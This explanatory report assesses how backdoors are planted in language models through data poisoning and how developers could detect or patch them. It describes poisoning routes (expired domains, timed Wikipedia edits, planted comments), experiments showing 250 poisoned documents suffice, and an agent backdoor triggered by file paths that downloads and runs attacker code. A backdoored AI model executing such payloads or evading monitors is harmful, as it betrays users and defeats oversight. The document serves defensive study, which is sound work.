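# Emergency security patches for frontier model training pipelines against hidden backdoors: feasibility and limits

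## What a security patch means for a trained model

A large language model learns to write text, and increasingly to operate software, by training on an enormous number of examples. A handful of companies build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Much of the training text comes from the open web, so outsiders have some influence over what the models learn. An attacker can use data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data to change what the trained model does. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue.

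Software companies patch newly discovered security holes, sometimes within days. There is no established equivalent for a backdoored language model, so this report uses "emergency patch" to mean a change that a developer makes at short notice to find or neutralise a backdoor. The change can be to the training data, the training procedure, the trained model or the deployed system.

### From web page to working assistant

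Developers begin by crawling the web with automated programs that follow links and save the text they find, including public code. Anyone who can publish a page or upload a file can therefore put text where a crawler may find it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a policy study of how attackers might subvert AI systems, that this route requires no access to the company. But an outsider cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it has the intended effect.

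The developer then filters the text, removing duplicates, spam and anything else judged useless or harmful. Outsiders can influence this step only indirectly, by trying to write text that will pass. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker with internal access who swaps the filter for a less accurate one, or who corrupts it while colleagues are still developing it.

The filtered text then goes into pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Poisoned text from the crawl influences those adjustments. An insider might also alter the stored dataset or replace a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training.

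Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Turning it into an assistant, or into an agent that can run commands and edit files, takes several later stages, collectively called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for results such as working code. Because most of this data is private, Banerjee and Aarne regard post-training mainly as an opportunity for insider attacks. They also suspect that companies vet the data less strictly than web text.

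Outsiders can also tamper with training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations commonly collect instructions and answers from crowdworkers or open-source communities, and that these contributions are hard to vet. Specialist contractors also sell data. Even ordinary users have a small opening if a company trains on their thumbs-up ratings, since a coordinated group could reward bad answers. Developers who start from somebody else's model face the further risk that the model may already be poisoned. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, warns of poisoned checkpoints as well as poisoned datasets.

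Attackers who poison different stages of post-training need not know of each other. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models a separate attack at each stage. When supervised fine-tuning preceded one common form of preference training, the effects of the two attacks added up, and splitting a fixed amount of poison between the stages worked better than putting it all in one. A developer who finds one poisoned dataset therefore has some reason to look for others.

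In the last step, deployment, the developer connects the model to a chat window, a programming interface or an agent's tools, and adds instructions, monitoring and limits on what the model may do. The weights no longer change, but an insider or intruder could still replace the file that holds them. Where conversations and ratings flow back to the developer, users also supply part of the data for future training.

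### A backdoor that answers in rhyme

Suppose a company trains a cooking assistant, and a prankster wants it to answer in rhyme whenever a question mentions the Belgian city of Ghent. The prankster publishes a few hundred web pages on which talk of Ghent leads into rhymed recipes. That is data poisoning. If the pages get through the filter and the model picks up the pattern, the assistant has a backdoor. Its trigger, the input feature that switches it on, is the mention of Ghent. Its payload, meaning what the model does once triggered, is the rhyme. Ask how to make waffles and the answer comes in prose; ask how they make waffles in Ghent and out come couplets. (A few hundred pages is not a silly number. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents sufficed.)

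Li and colleagues list triggers that are broader than a single word, including long text templates, themes and cues that carry over from one language to another. They suggest thinking of triggers as conditional patterns rather than strings. The prankster's real trigger might be any Flemish city, and Ghent just the first one someone noticed.

To measure the backdoor, testers ask the assistant 200 different questions about Ghent. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, so if 150 answers rhyme, the rate is 75%. That figure assumes one answer per question. If the testers allow ten answers per question and count a success when any of them rhymes, the same model's rate can only stay the same or rise.

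The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), reported on a study in which researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining text and achieved an attack success rate of 92.7%. They sampled 32 answers to each triggered prompt and counted the attack as a success if any answer contained the attacker's command. The average rate for a single answer could therefore be anywhere from about 3% (one hit in 32 on each successful prompt) to 92.7% (all 32). If every prompt were equally susceptible and the attempts were independent, it would be about 8%, which would still be alarming in an agent that runs thousands of tasks a day.

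### No line to delete

If the cooking assistant were an ordinary program, the rhyming would come from an instruction in its source code that sends any request containing "Ghent" to a verse-writing routine. A programmer would find the instruction, delete it and ship the corrected program. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines patching as applying a change to installed software that corrects security or functionality problems or adds capabilities. According to *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), the correction is often simple and confined to one place.

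A language model also runs on code, but that code contains nothing about Ghent. The behaviour comes from the weights, which TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes as billions of numbers that collectively determine how the model behaves. Training adjusted these numbers a little at a time in response to the rhymed pages and everything else in the dataset, so an engineer cannot open the file and find a faulty line. Some of the weights that make the model rhyme about Ghent may also encode what it knows about Belgium, recipes and verse.

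Some backdoors, however, do have a specific location in the model. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor without retraining by directly editing fewer than ten dormant neurons, units that rarely activate. A defender who has the original weights can look for such an edit by comparing them with the current ones. The implanted neurons show up as large changes to a few groups of weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shifts weights broadly.

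No such comparison is possible when the pretraining data was poisoned, because the model learned the poison along with the rest of the text and a clean version of the finished model never existed. A checkpoint from before the poison would be of limited help, because it also differs from the finished model in everything legitimate that the model learned afterwards.

The obvious repair is to retrain the model on corrected data, but the cost can lead developers to leave a known fault in place. Lohn and Hoffman recount that OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3, its main language model at the time, and judged it not serious enough to justify retraining at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. A backdoor might well justify that cost or more.

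### Four places to make the change

A backdoored model has no single line of code to fix, but a defender can intervene in four places. The company could find the rhymed pages in the training data and delete them, rewrite them, or block the site they came from. It could change the training procedure so that a small cluster of odd pages has less influence on the weights. It could examine the trained model for a backdoor and adjust the weights to weaken what it finds. Or it could leave the weights alone and change the deployed system, for example by intercepting questions about Ghent, checking answers for verse before they reach the customer, or taking the assistant offline.

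Patches to the data and the training procedure protect only future models. Deleting a poisoned page does not change a model that has already trained on it, so the assistant will keep rhyming until the company trains a replacement. Changes to the trained model or the deployed system can protect people who use the assistant today, but they do not keep the same pages out of the next training run. A company in a hurry would probably start with the deployed system and still have to fix the data later. System changes also reach only the copies that the company controls, so anyone else running a copy of the weights would not have the company's verse filter.

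Researchers classify backdoor defences in several ways. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which proposes rewriting training examples, sorts them into those that act before, during and after training. Banerjee and Aarne use four categories: infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing, and "AI control", which means monitoring and restricting a model that its operators do not fully trust. Infrastructure security keeps attackers out, so by itself it does not protect against a backdoor already in the model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) discusses defences at only two levels, the data and the deployed model's actions. It favours monitoring actions, arguing that this is more practical because nobody can guarantee clean data.

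An input filter is arguably not a patch in the traditional security sense. In NIST's guidance, Souppaya and Scarfone write that only a patch, update or upgrade can completely eliminate a vulnerability without removing functionality, whereas a firewall makes it harder to exploit. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, likewise treats temporary alternatives separately from routine and emergency patching. This distinction is sound and matters whenever a developer announces a fix, but very few fixes for language models would meet a definition that required complete elimination. Lohn and Hoffman concluded in 2022 that the security community should put more weight on mitigations, since patches for machine-learning systems might be slow, partial or unavailable.

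### What would count as success

A successful patch must find or neutralise the backdoor, preserve the model's abilities, withstand an attacker who knows about the patch, be verifiable, and arrive in time.

Li and colleagues distinguish detection, which identifies a suspicious model or component, from remediation, which makes the harmful behaviour less likely without retraining. Detection alone is useful because the developer can then withdraw the model. Remediation should reduce the attack success rate, from 75% to nearly zero in the Ghent case, and the reduction should hold when testers allow several attempts. More standard training does not reliably achieve this. The think tank IFP cites a 2024 experiment in which planted backdoors survived standard safety training.

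A patch must also keep the model useful. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the aim of poisoning defences as reducing the effect of the poison while preserving the model's utility. If a backdoor makes an assistant rhyme about Ghent, refusing every question about Belgium would stop the rhyming but also block harmless questions about Belgian cooking. Lohn and Hoffman give a real example from a related problem, in which slight changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. The winning entry in a competition to fix this cut accuracy from 79% to 62%, needed additional training on over a billion images, and was still fooled by the same kind of change more than half the time.

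An attacker who learns how a patch works will try to design around it. If a patch screens answers for rhyme, for example, the attacker can switch to blank verse. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software firm Exabeam, raises this problem in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, in response to Microsoft's proposal that AI agents inspect weights for tampering. He argues that catching the researchers' own test edits does not show that the scanner can reliably detect attacks designed to evade it. The same objection applies to most laboratory results on backdoor defences. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, concludes that most training-time defences are largely ineffective against stealthy backdoors whose poisoned examples look statistically normal.

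A patch is harder to verify for a model than for software. A software vendor can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, so that customers can check that they have the genuine patch. A hash can also confirm which weights a server is running, but not whether those weights contain a backdoor, so the developer has to rely on tests. Suppose the patched model answers 300 fresh questions about Ghent without a rhyme. A backdoor that still fired 1% of the time would pass that test about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and this is the favourable case, in which the testers know what to ask about. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

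Souppaya and Scarfone note that deploying an ordinary software patch quickly shortens the attacker's window but raises the risk of disruption, while testing it first lowers that risk but gives the attacker more time. For a model, the slowest remedy is retraining, which may also be the most thorough. How soon a patch is needed therefore depends on what the backdoor's payload can do. If it only makes a cooking assistant rhyme, the repair can wait for the next release. If it affects an agent with permission to run commands on company servers, the developer may have to accept a crude restriction immediately and make a proper repair later.

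### Known trigger, or only a suspicion

The number of these tests a defender can attempt depends on what the defender knows at the outset. Sometimes the defender knows the trigger because a customer reported the rhymes, an insider confessed or the prankster bragged. The defender can then search the training data for "Ghent", block the word at the input, measure the attack success rate before and after a repair, and use triggered examples to train the behaviour away. The defender still has to check whether this is the whole trigger, because blocking "Ghent" achieves little if the Dutch spelling, "Gent", also works.

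More often, defenders only suspect a backdoor, perhaps because a data supplier has had a break-in or an agent has once behaved oddly in a way nobody can reproduce. Li and colleagues state that defenders typically know neither the form of the trigger nor which training examples are poisoned. They may have a small set of harmful requests with safe answers, some ordinary conversations, or an earlier version of the model for comparison. Using this material involves guessing what the backdoor does, and Li and colleagues warn that the defence may fail or even backfire if the guess is wrong. A company that tests for dangerous recipes will not find a backdoor that makes the model write in rhyme. Similarly, asking 300 questions about soup will not reveal a backdoor triggered by a mention of Ghent, however carefully the testers read the answers.

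A defender who knows a backdoor's payload but not its trigger can start by searching the training data for that behaviour, which Banerjee and Aarne consider more tractable than searching for poison in general. A defender's options also depend on access to the model. The developer has white-box access, meaning that it can examine the weights and internal activations. A customer who rents the same model through a programming interface may see only its text output, and has to decide from that whether to keep using it.

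## How poisoned text gets into training data

An outsider who wants to poison a model needs a crawler to save the planted material and the developer's filters to let it through. Much early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for someone with little money and no inside access to poison a dataset. Both exploited how people share large datasets.

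### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Many datasets of captioned pictures are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, because storing and sharing hundreds of millions of images would be expensive and legally awkward. Users have to download the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years after the list was published. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve a different picture from the same address. Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60.

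The researchers bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests, without returning any pictures, to see whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Replacing 1,000 images per target in a private copy of LAION-400M made the resulting model mislabel six of ten target pictures. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already used the trick, and found none.

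Wikipedia matters more for language models. It forbids crawling of the live site, so developers download complete copies, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a copy made during those minutes keeps the vandalised text permanently. The process copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of English articles. Wikipedia would probably block the accounts responsible long before they edited that many, but a poisoner needs far less than 6.5%. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

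The researchers told the maintainers of the image datasets what they had found, and the response is an example of a quick repair to a training pipeline that required no new technique. The maintainers of six datasets began publishing a hash for every image, so that a downloader can check whether the picture is still the one the maintainer saw. The researchers also added this check as an option in img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. With the check on, buying a lapsed domain doesn't help an attacker, because the program discards any picture that has changed.

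Checking hashes also discards images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to many people preferring an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

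A hash also cannot help if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainer first saw it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that it could include moderators' corrections. They estimated that a one-day delay would catch 90% of the edits that moderators eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the process. It also offers no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, because nobody has a trusted original to compare it with.

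### Comments on other people's pages

Common Crawl supplies nearly all the text in several large open datasets, which makes it a much bigger target than Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested comment sections as a way in, since they let strangers add text to sites they do not own. The researchers used pages that Common Crawl had already saved and posted nothing on real sites. They replaced existing comments with planted ones averaging about 37 words, then ran the pages through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

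In a sample of roughly 182,000 web pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that strips menus and other clutter from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Then 28.8% of the pages passed simple rules on such things as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a test for English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three filters. Multiplying the rates for each stage (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a randomly chosen page puts planted text in the training data.

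At this low rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages, the number that sufficed in the Anthropic experiment, would need to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

The 0.13% figure could understate or overstate the risk. Most crawled pages have no comments, and an attacker would skip those. On pages that do have them, the chance is about 4%, so thousands of attempts might be enough. In a separate count, however, fewer than a quarter of pages with comments let people post without an account, and the simulation left out the spam filters and moderators that would stop many posts on live sites. A page with one short planted comment may also affect a model less than a document made up entirely of poisoned text.

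Whether a page passed Dolma 3's filters seems to have depended more on the rest of the page than on the planted comment. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not far above the 5.5% for poisoned pages. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, the pass rate did not significantly improve. One fix they suggest is to remove comments before processing the page, though this would also discard any useful discussion in them.

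Advertisements, another way to put text on someone else's page, turned out not to work for poisoning training data. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages, because the crawler saves a page without running the scripts that fetch advertisements.

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on planted text that praised one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model (1.3 billion weights) preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank to under three percentage points. The planted preference had no trigger, so the experiment shows that comments can bias a model but not whether they can give it a backdoor.

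### The claim about DeepSeek R1

All of this evidence comes from simulations and private copies. The best-known claim of a real attack concerns R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post on the website of 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI.

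Pliny is known for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Pliny keeps a collection of them for more than 25 models on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to the post, R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt referred to Pliny's jailbreaks and asked the model to behave accordingly. The post also reports that this worked without a live internet connection.

Figueroa and Pliny infer that DeepSeek trained R1 on the GitHub collection and that this training caused the behaviour. They do not show that the collection was in DeepSeek's training data, or compare R1 with a similar model not trained on it. They treat the prompt's success as confirmation. They also note that a participant in online discussions in July 2024 had predicted that planted text would take about six months to surface in new models. The timing fits, but it would fit any other text published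 that summer equally well.

R1 may simply have been easy to jailbreak. HiddenLayer's *Deepsht exposing the security risks of DeepSeek-R1*, an assessment by a security company, found the model vulnerable to jailbreaks in general, so one more successful jailbreak is weak evidence about its cause. R1 could also have learned who Pliny is from social media or news coverage and played the part that the prompt described. In that case the training data contributed, but not necessarily the GitHub files, and there may be no backdoor in any useful sense. Running the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's would help test this. If it worked just as often, there would be no good reason to think a trigger had been planted.

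Live web search is another possible cause. The post rules it out for R1, but it may explain a similar stunt. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes how Pliny got Qwen, a Chinese chatbot, to produce obscene song lyrics. Some observers attributed this to poisoned training data. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security firm Cato Networks, said the model had used its search tool to find Pliny's GitHub page and picked up the lyrics there. He classed this as indirect prompt injection, an attack that works through material the model reads while answering.

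DeepSeek quite plausibly trained on public GitHub files, including Pliny's, but no one has proven that Pliny's files created a backdoor. This matters for patching the model, because removing those files from the next training run would help if they caused the behaviour but would achieve almost nothing if R1 was just bad at refusing.

### Propaganda sites

Claims about Russian propaganda often involve the same confusion between training and search. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined "LLM grooming" attribute to the network a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat its claims. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covered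 a study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The headline refers to training data, but the article quotes NewsGuard on "retrieved data", which is text a chatbot looks up when it answers.

There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes look up these sites. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish group CheckFirst, found chatbots citing them as sources. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts repeatedly to four popular chatbots and got 416 answers, of which 5% repeated false claims and 8% linked to Pravda sites. Nearly all the links came in answers to narrow questions on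 subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered, so Alyukov and colleagues blame gaps in the available information more than deliberate manipulation. But the chatbots they tested could search the web, so the results are weak evidence about training data either way.

A more direct check is to search the archives that developers train on. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the about two billion items in each monthly crawl, and a developer may filter the articles out.

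To find out which text had reached a model, the investigators tested the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could continue the article word for word. It reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It could not reproduce text from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or each may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorise it. The investigators could not run the test on most Pravda material because the model's training data ended in December 2023.

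A Chinese operation called Glassbridge had mixed success. Its websites use scripts to load their articles, so Common Crawl had saved empty pages, just as it had missed the advertisements. This was mostly luck, since a crawler that runs scripts could read the articles. But paid press releases on the same sites load without scripts, and Llama could reproduce one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word.

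The RT article and the press release are good evidence that propaganda can get into a major developer's training data. Nobody has shown that either contained a trigger or was written with language models in mind.

### Developers with private data

Graf and colleagues traced a planted comment from a web page into the Dolma 3 dataset, but outsiders cannot do this for frontier companies, whose full training datasets are not public. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which several Anthropic researchers co-wrote, describes the pretraining data of language models in general as "vast, uncurated" text from the public web. Its experiment placed the poison directly in an open dataset, so it did not test whether any company's filters would catch it. Graf and colleagues warn that the large companies' crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in what they visit, how often they return and what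 they discard. DFRLab expects smaller developers and those releasing open models to be more exposed, since they rely more on public archives and are less likely to filter rigorously.

Llama 3.1 comes closest to a real test, because Meta filters its own data and outsiders can still query the raw model. But the RT article might have come from a copy on another site, and DFRLab estimates that the model was already about two generations behind the frontier in April 2026. This method does not work well on commercial chatbots, because post-training changes how they respond and obscures what they memorised.

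Secrecy gives these companies some protection. An attacker can run Dolma 3's published filters and see what passes, but has to guess at a private company's. The protection disappears if someone steals the filters or works out their rules, as intelligence officers do in the fictional scenario that introduces Banerjee and Aarne's report. Secrecy also makes the companies' assurances hard to check. IFP proposes a $250 million government pilot that would include simulated attacks on leading developers' data selection, and Banerjee and Aarne want security firms to try to poison frontier models in government-led exercises. A company could measure its own equivalent of Graf and colleagues' 0.13% by planting harmless, recognisable pages and counting how many reach the final dataset.

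## How much poison is needed, and whether later training removes it

Planted text that gets past the filters helps an attacker only if there is enough of it to change the model's behavior and the change persists through post-training. To test this, researchers have to poison their own models, usually by training them from scratch. That is expensive, so experiments are few and use models far smaller than frontier ones.

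Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to track the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with a harmful request when the prompt contained a trigger. The fourth was meant to bias the model without any trigger, for example towards one brand of printer.

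All the attacks except the one meant to make models comply with harmful requests survived post-training, in the sense that poisoned models still behaved measurably differently from clean ones. Even a small measurable difference counted, but the gibberish backdoor had a large effect. Poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts and wrote normally otherwise. The effect was still measurable when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001%.

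Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment could not show whether an attack depends on the share of poisoned text or on the amount. For a company that trains on ten trillion tokens, a share of 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, a hundred times what they planted, and few attackers could manage that. If the attack depends on the amount instead, a bigger training set gives no such protection.

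### 250 documents at every size

*Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that earlier researchers had generally assumed an attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the training data. The figure of 250 documents comes from an experiment UK AISI worked on with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

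The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the training data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

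The payload was again gibberish, which the researchers measured by perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model. They had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as noticeable damage.

The backdoor worked in all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but in none with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by the end of training by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the other three, according to Anthropic's published charts. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

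The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, about 0.001% for the model with 2 billion weights, 0.0003% at 7 billion and 0.00016% at 13 billion. The attack did not weaken as the poison's share of the training text fell more than twentyfold.

The backdoor also appeared after the models had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of what other data they had been trained on by then. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250. The two largest began to produce gibberish after only 100 to 125, so the attacks that failed with 100 documents were fairly close to working.

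Because the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned documents, a filter might stop it without catching them all. A filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few to work in these experiments. But an attacker who expected that filter could plant 625 and still have 250 left.

The planted behaviour was very simple, since producing gibberish takes no skill and any gibberish will do. Anthropic says the experiment used "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful ones. Souly and colleagues also tested these models straight after pretraining, without first training them to act as assistants.

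A second experiment used a slightly more demanding payload, which made the model switch from English to German. To save money, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued training it on data containing 0.1% to 5% poison. The attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples, while their share of the training data had little effect.

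Packing many poisoned examples into the same training batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to its weights to learn the backdoor, however many poisoned examples contribute to each adjustment. In a related test, the backdoor needed about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. With 1,024 examples in a batch, that is about 4,000 examples, far more than 250.

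### Poison in the fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues then poisoned fine-tuning data, this time with a harmful payload. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

They fitted a formula to the results:

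success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and b is the number of poisoned ones. Each extra poisoned example shrinks 0.86^b, which brings the exponent closer to zero. Since n raised to a power near zero is close to 1 even when n is large, the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so it is safer to rely on the general finding that dataset size matters little than on the exact numbers.

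They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that switched the model to German needed somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

However, the number of poisoned examples needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights. At the highest rate tested, 20 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80%. At a sixteenth of that rate, the attack needed 90. So "near-constant" means constant for a given training recipe, which the developer chooses.

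### More clean training

The simplest remedy for a developer would be for ordinary training to remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this by continuing to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Because they had only three such mixtures to compare, they did not try to explain why the speed varied.

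In another run, they poisoned the model near the end of pretraining and then completed the original schedule with clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell quickly at first, then more gradually. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, but the real trigger often still worked. Continued clean training may therefore make a backdoor harder to discover by accident well before removing it.

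Training aimed at the payload worked much better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut it to below 30%, though not to zero. But the researchers chose these examples because they knew the backdoor produced German, and a developer who only suspected a backdoor could not do the same.

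When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with up to 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell nearly to zero. This is encouraging for small models with simple backdoors. But Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish-producing backdoors survive post-training, and Souly and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive on whether later training removes backdoors.

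### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a more dangerous payload over a longer sequence of training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the data. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one planted command could do many kinds of damage.

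The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it, such as in a support ticket. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker has nothing more to do once the model is in use.

The table gives the attack success rate after each stage of training, averaged over three runs. In every column except the last, testers allowed 32 attempts per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked.

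| Trigger | Weights | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Final model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
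| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

With a single attempt, the attack's success rate on the largest model fell from 92.7% to 50.9%, so a user who happened to mention such a path had about an even chance of setting off the attack the first time.

Clean supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more active, and the later training stages then changed it little. According to the researchers, a freshly pretrained model does not yet know the conversation format that an agent uses, so it cannot act on what it learned from the poison. Fine-tuning teaches the format, and the backdoor emerges with the agent's other skills. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss the backdoor.

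Average success rose with model size, but individual runs varied widely. For the path trigger, the three runs at 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Those at 4 billion ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%, so the larger model's advantage is fairly clear. For the rare string, the ranges overlap, and there were only three runs per size.

It is harder to tell how much of the difference between the triggers comes from the triggers themselves, because they appeared in different kinds of tasks. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is natural. The rare string appeared in material attached to unrelated tasks, such as finding recently changed files. Downloading and running a program is much odder there, which may account for part of the gap.

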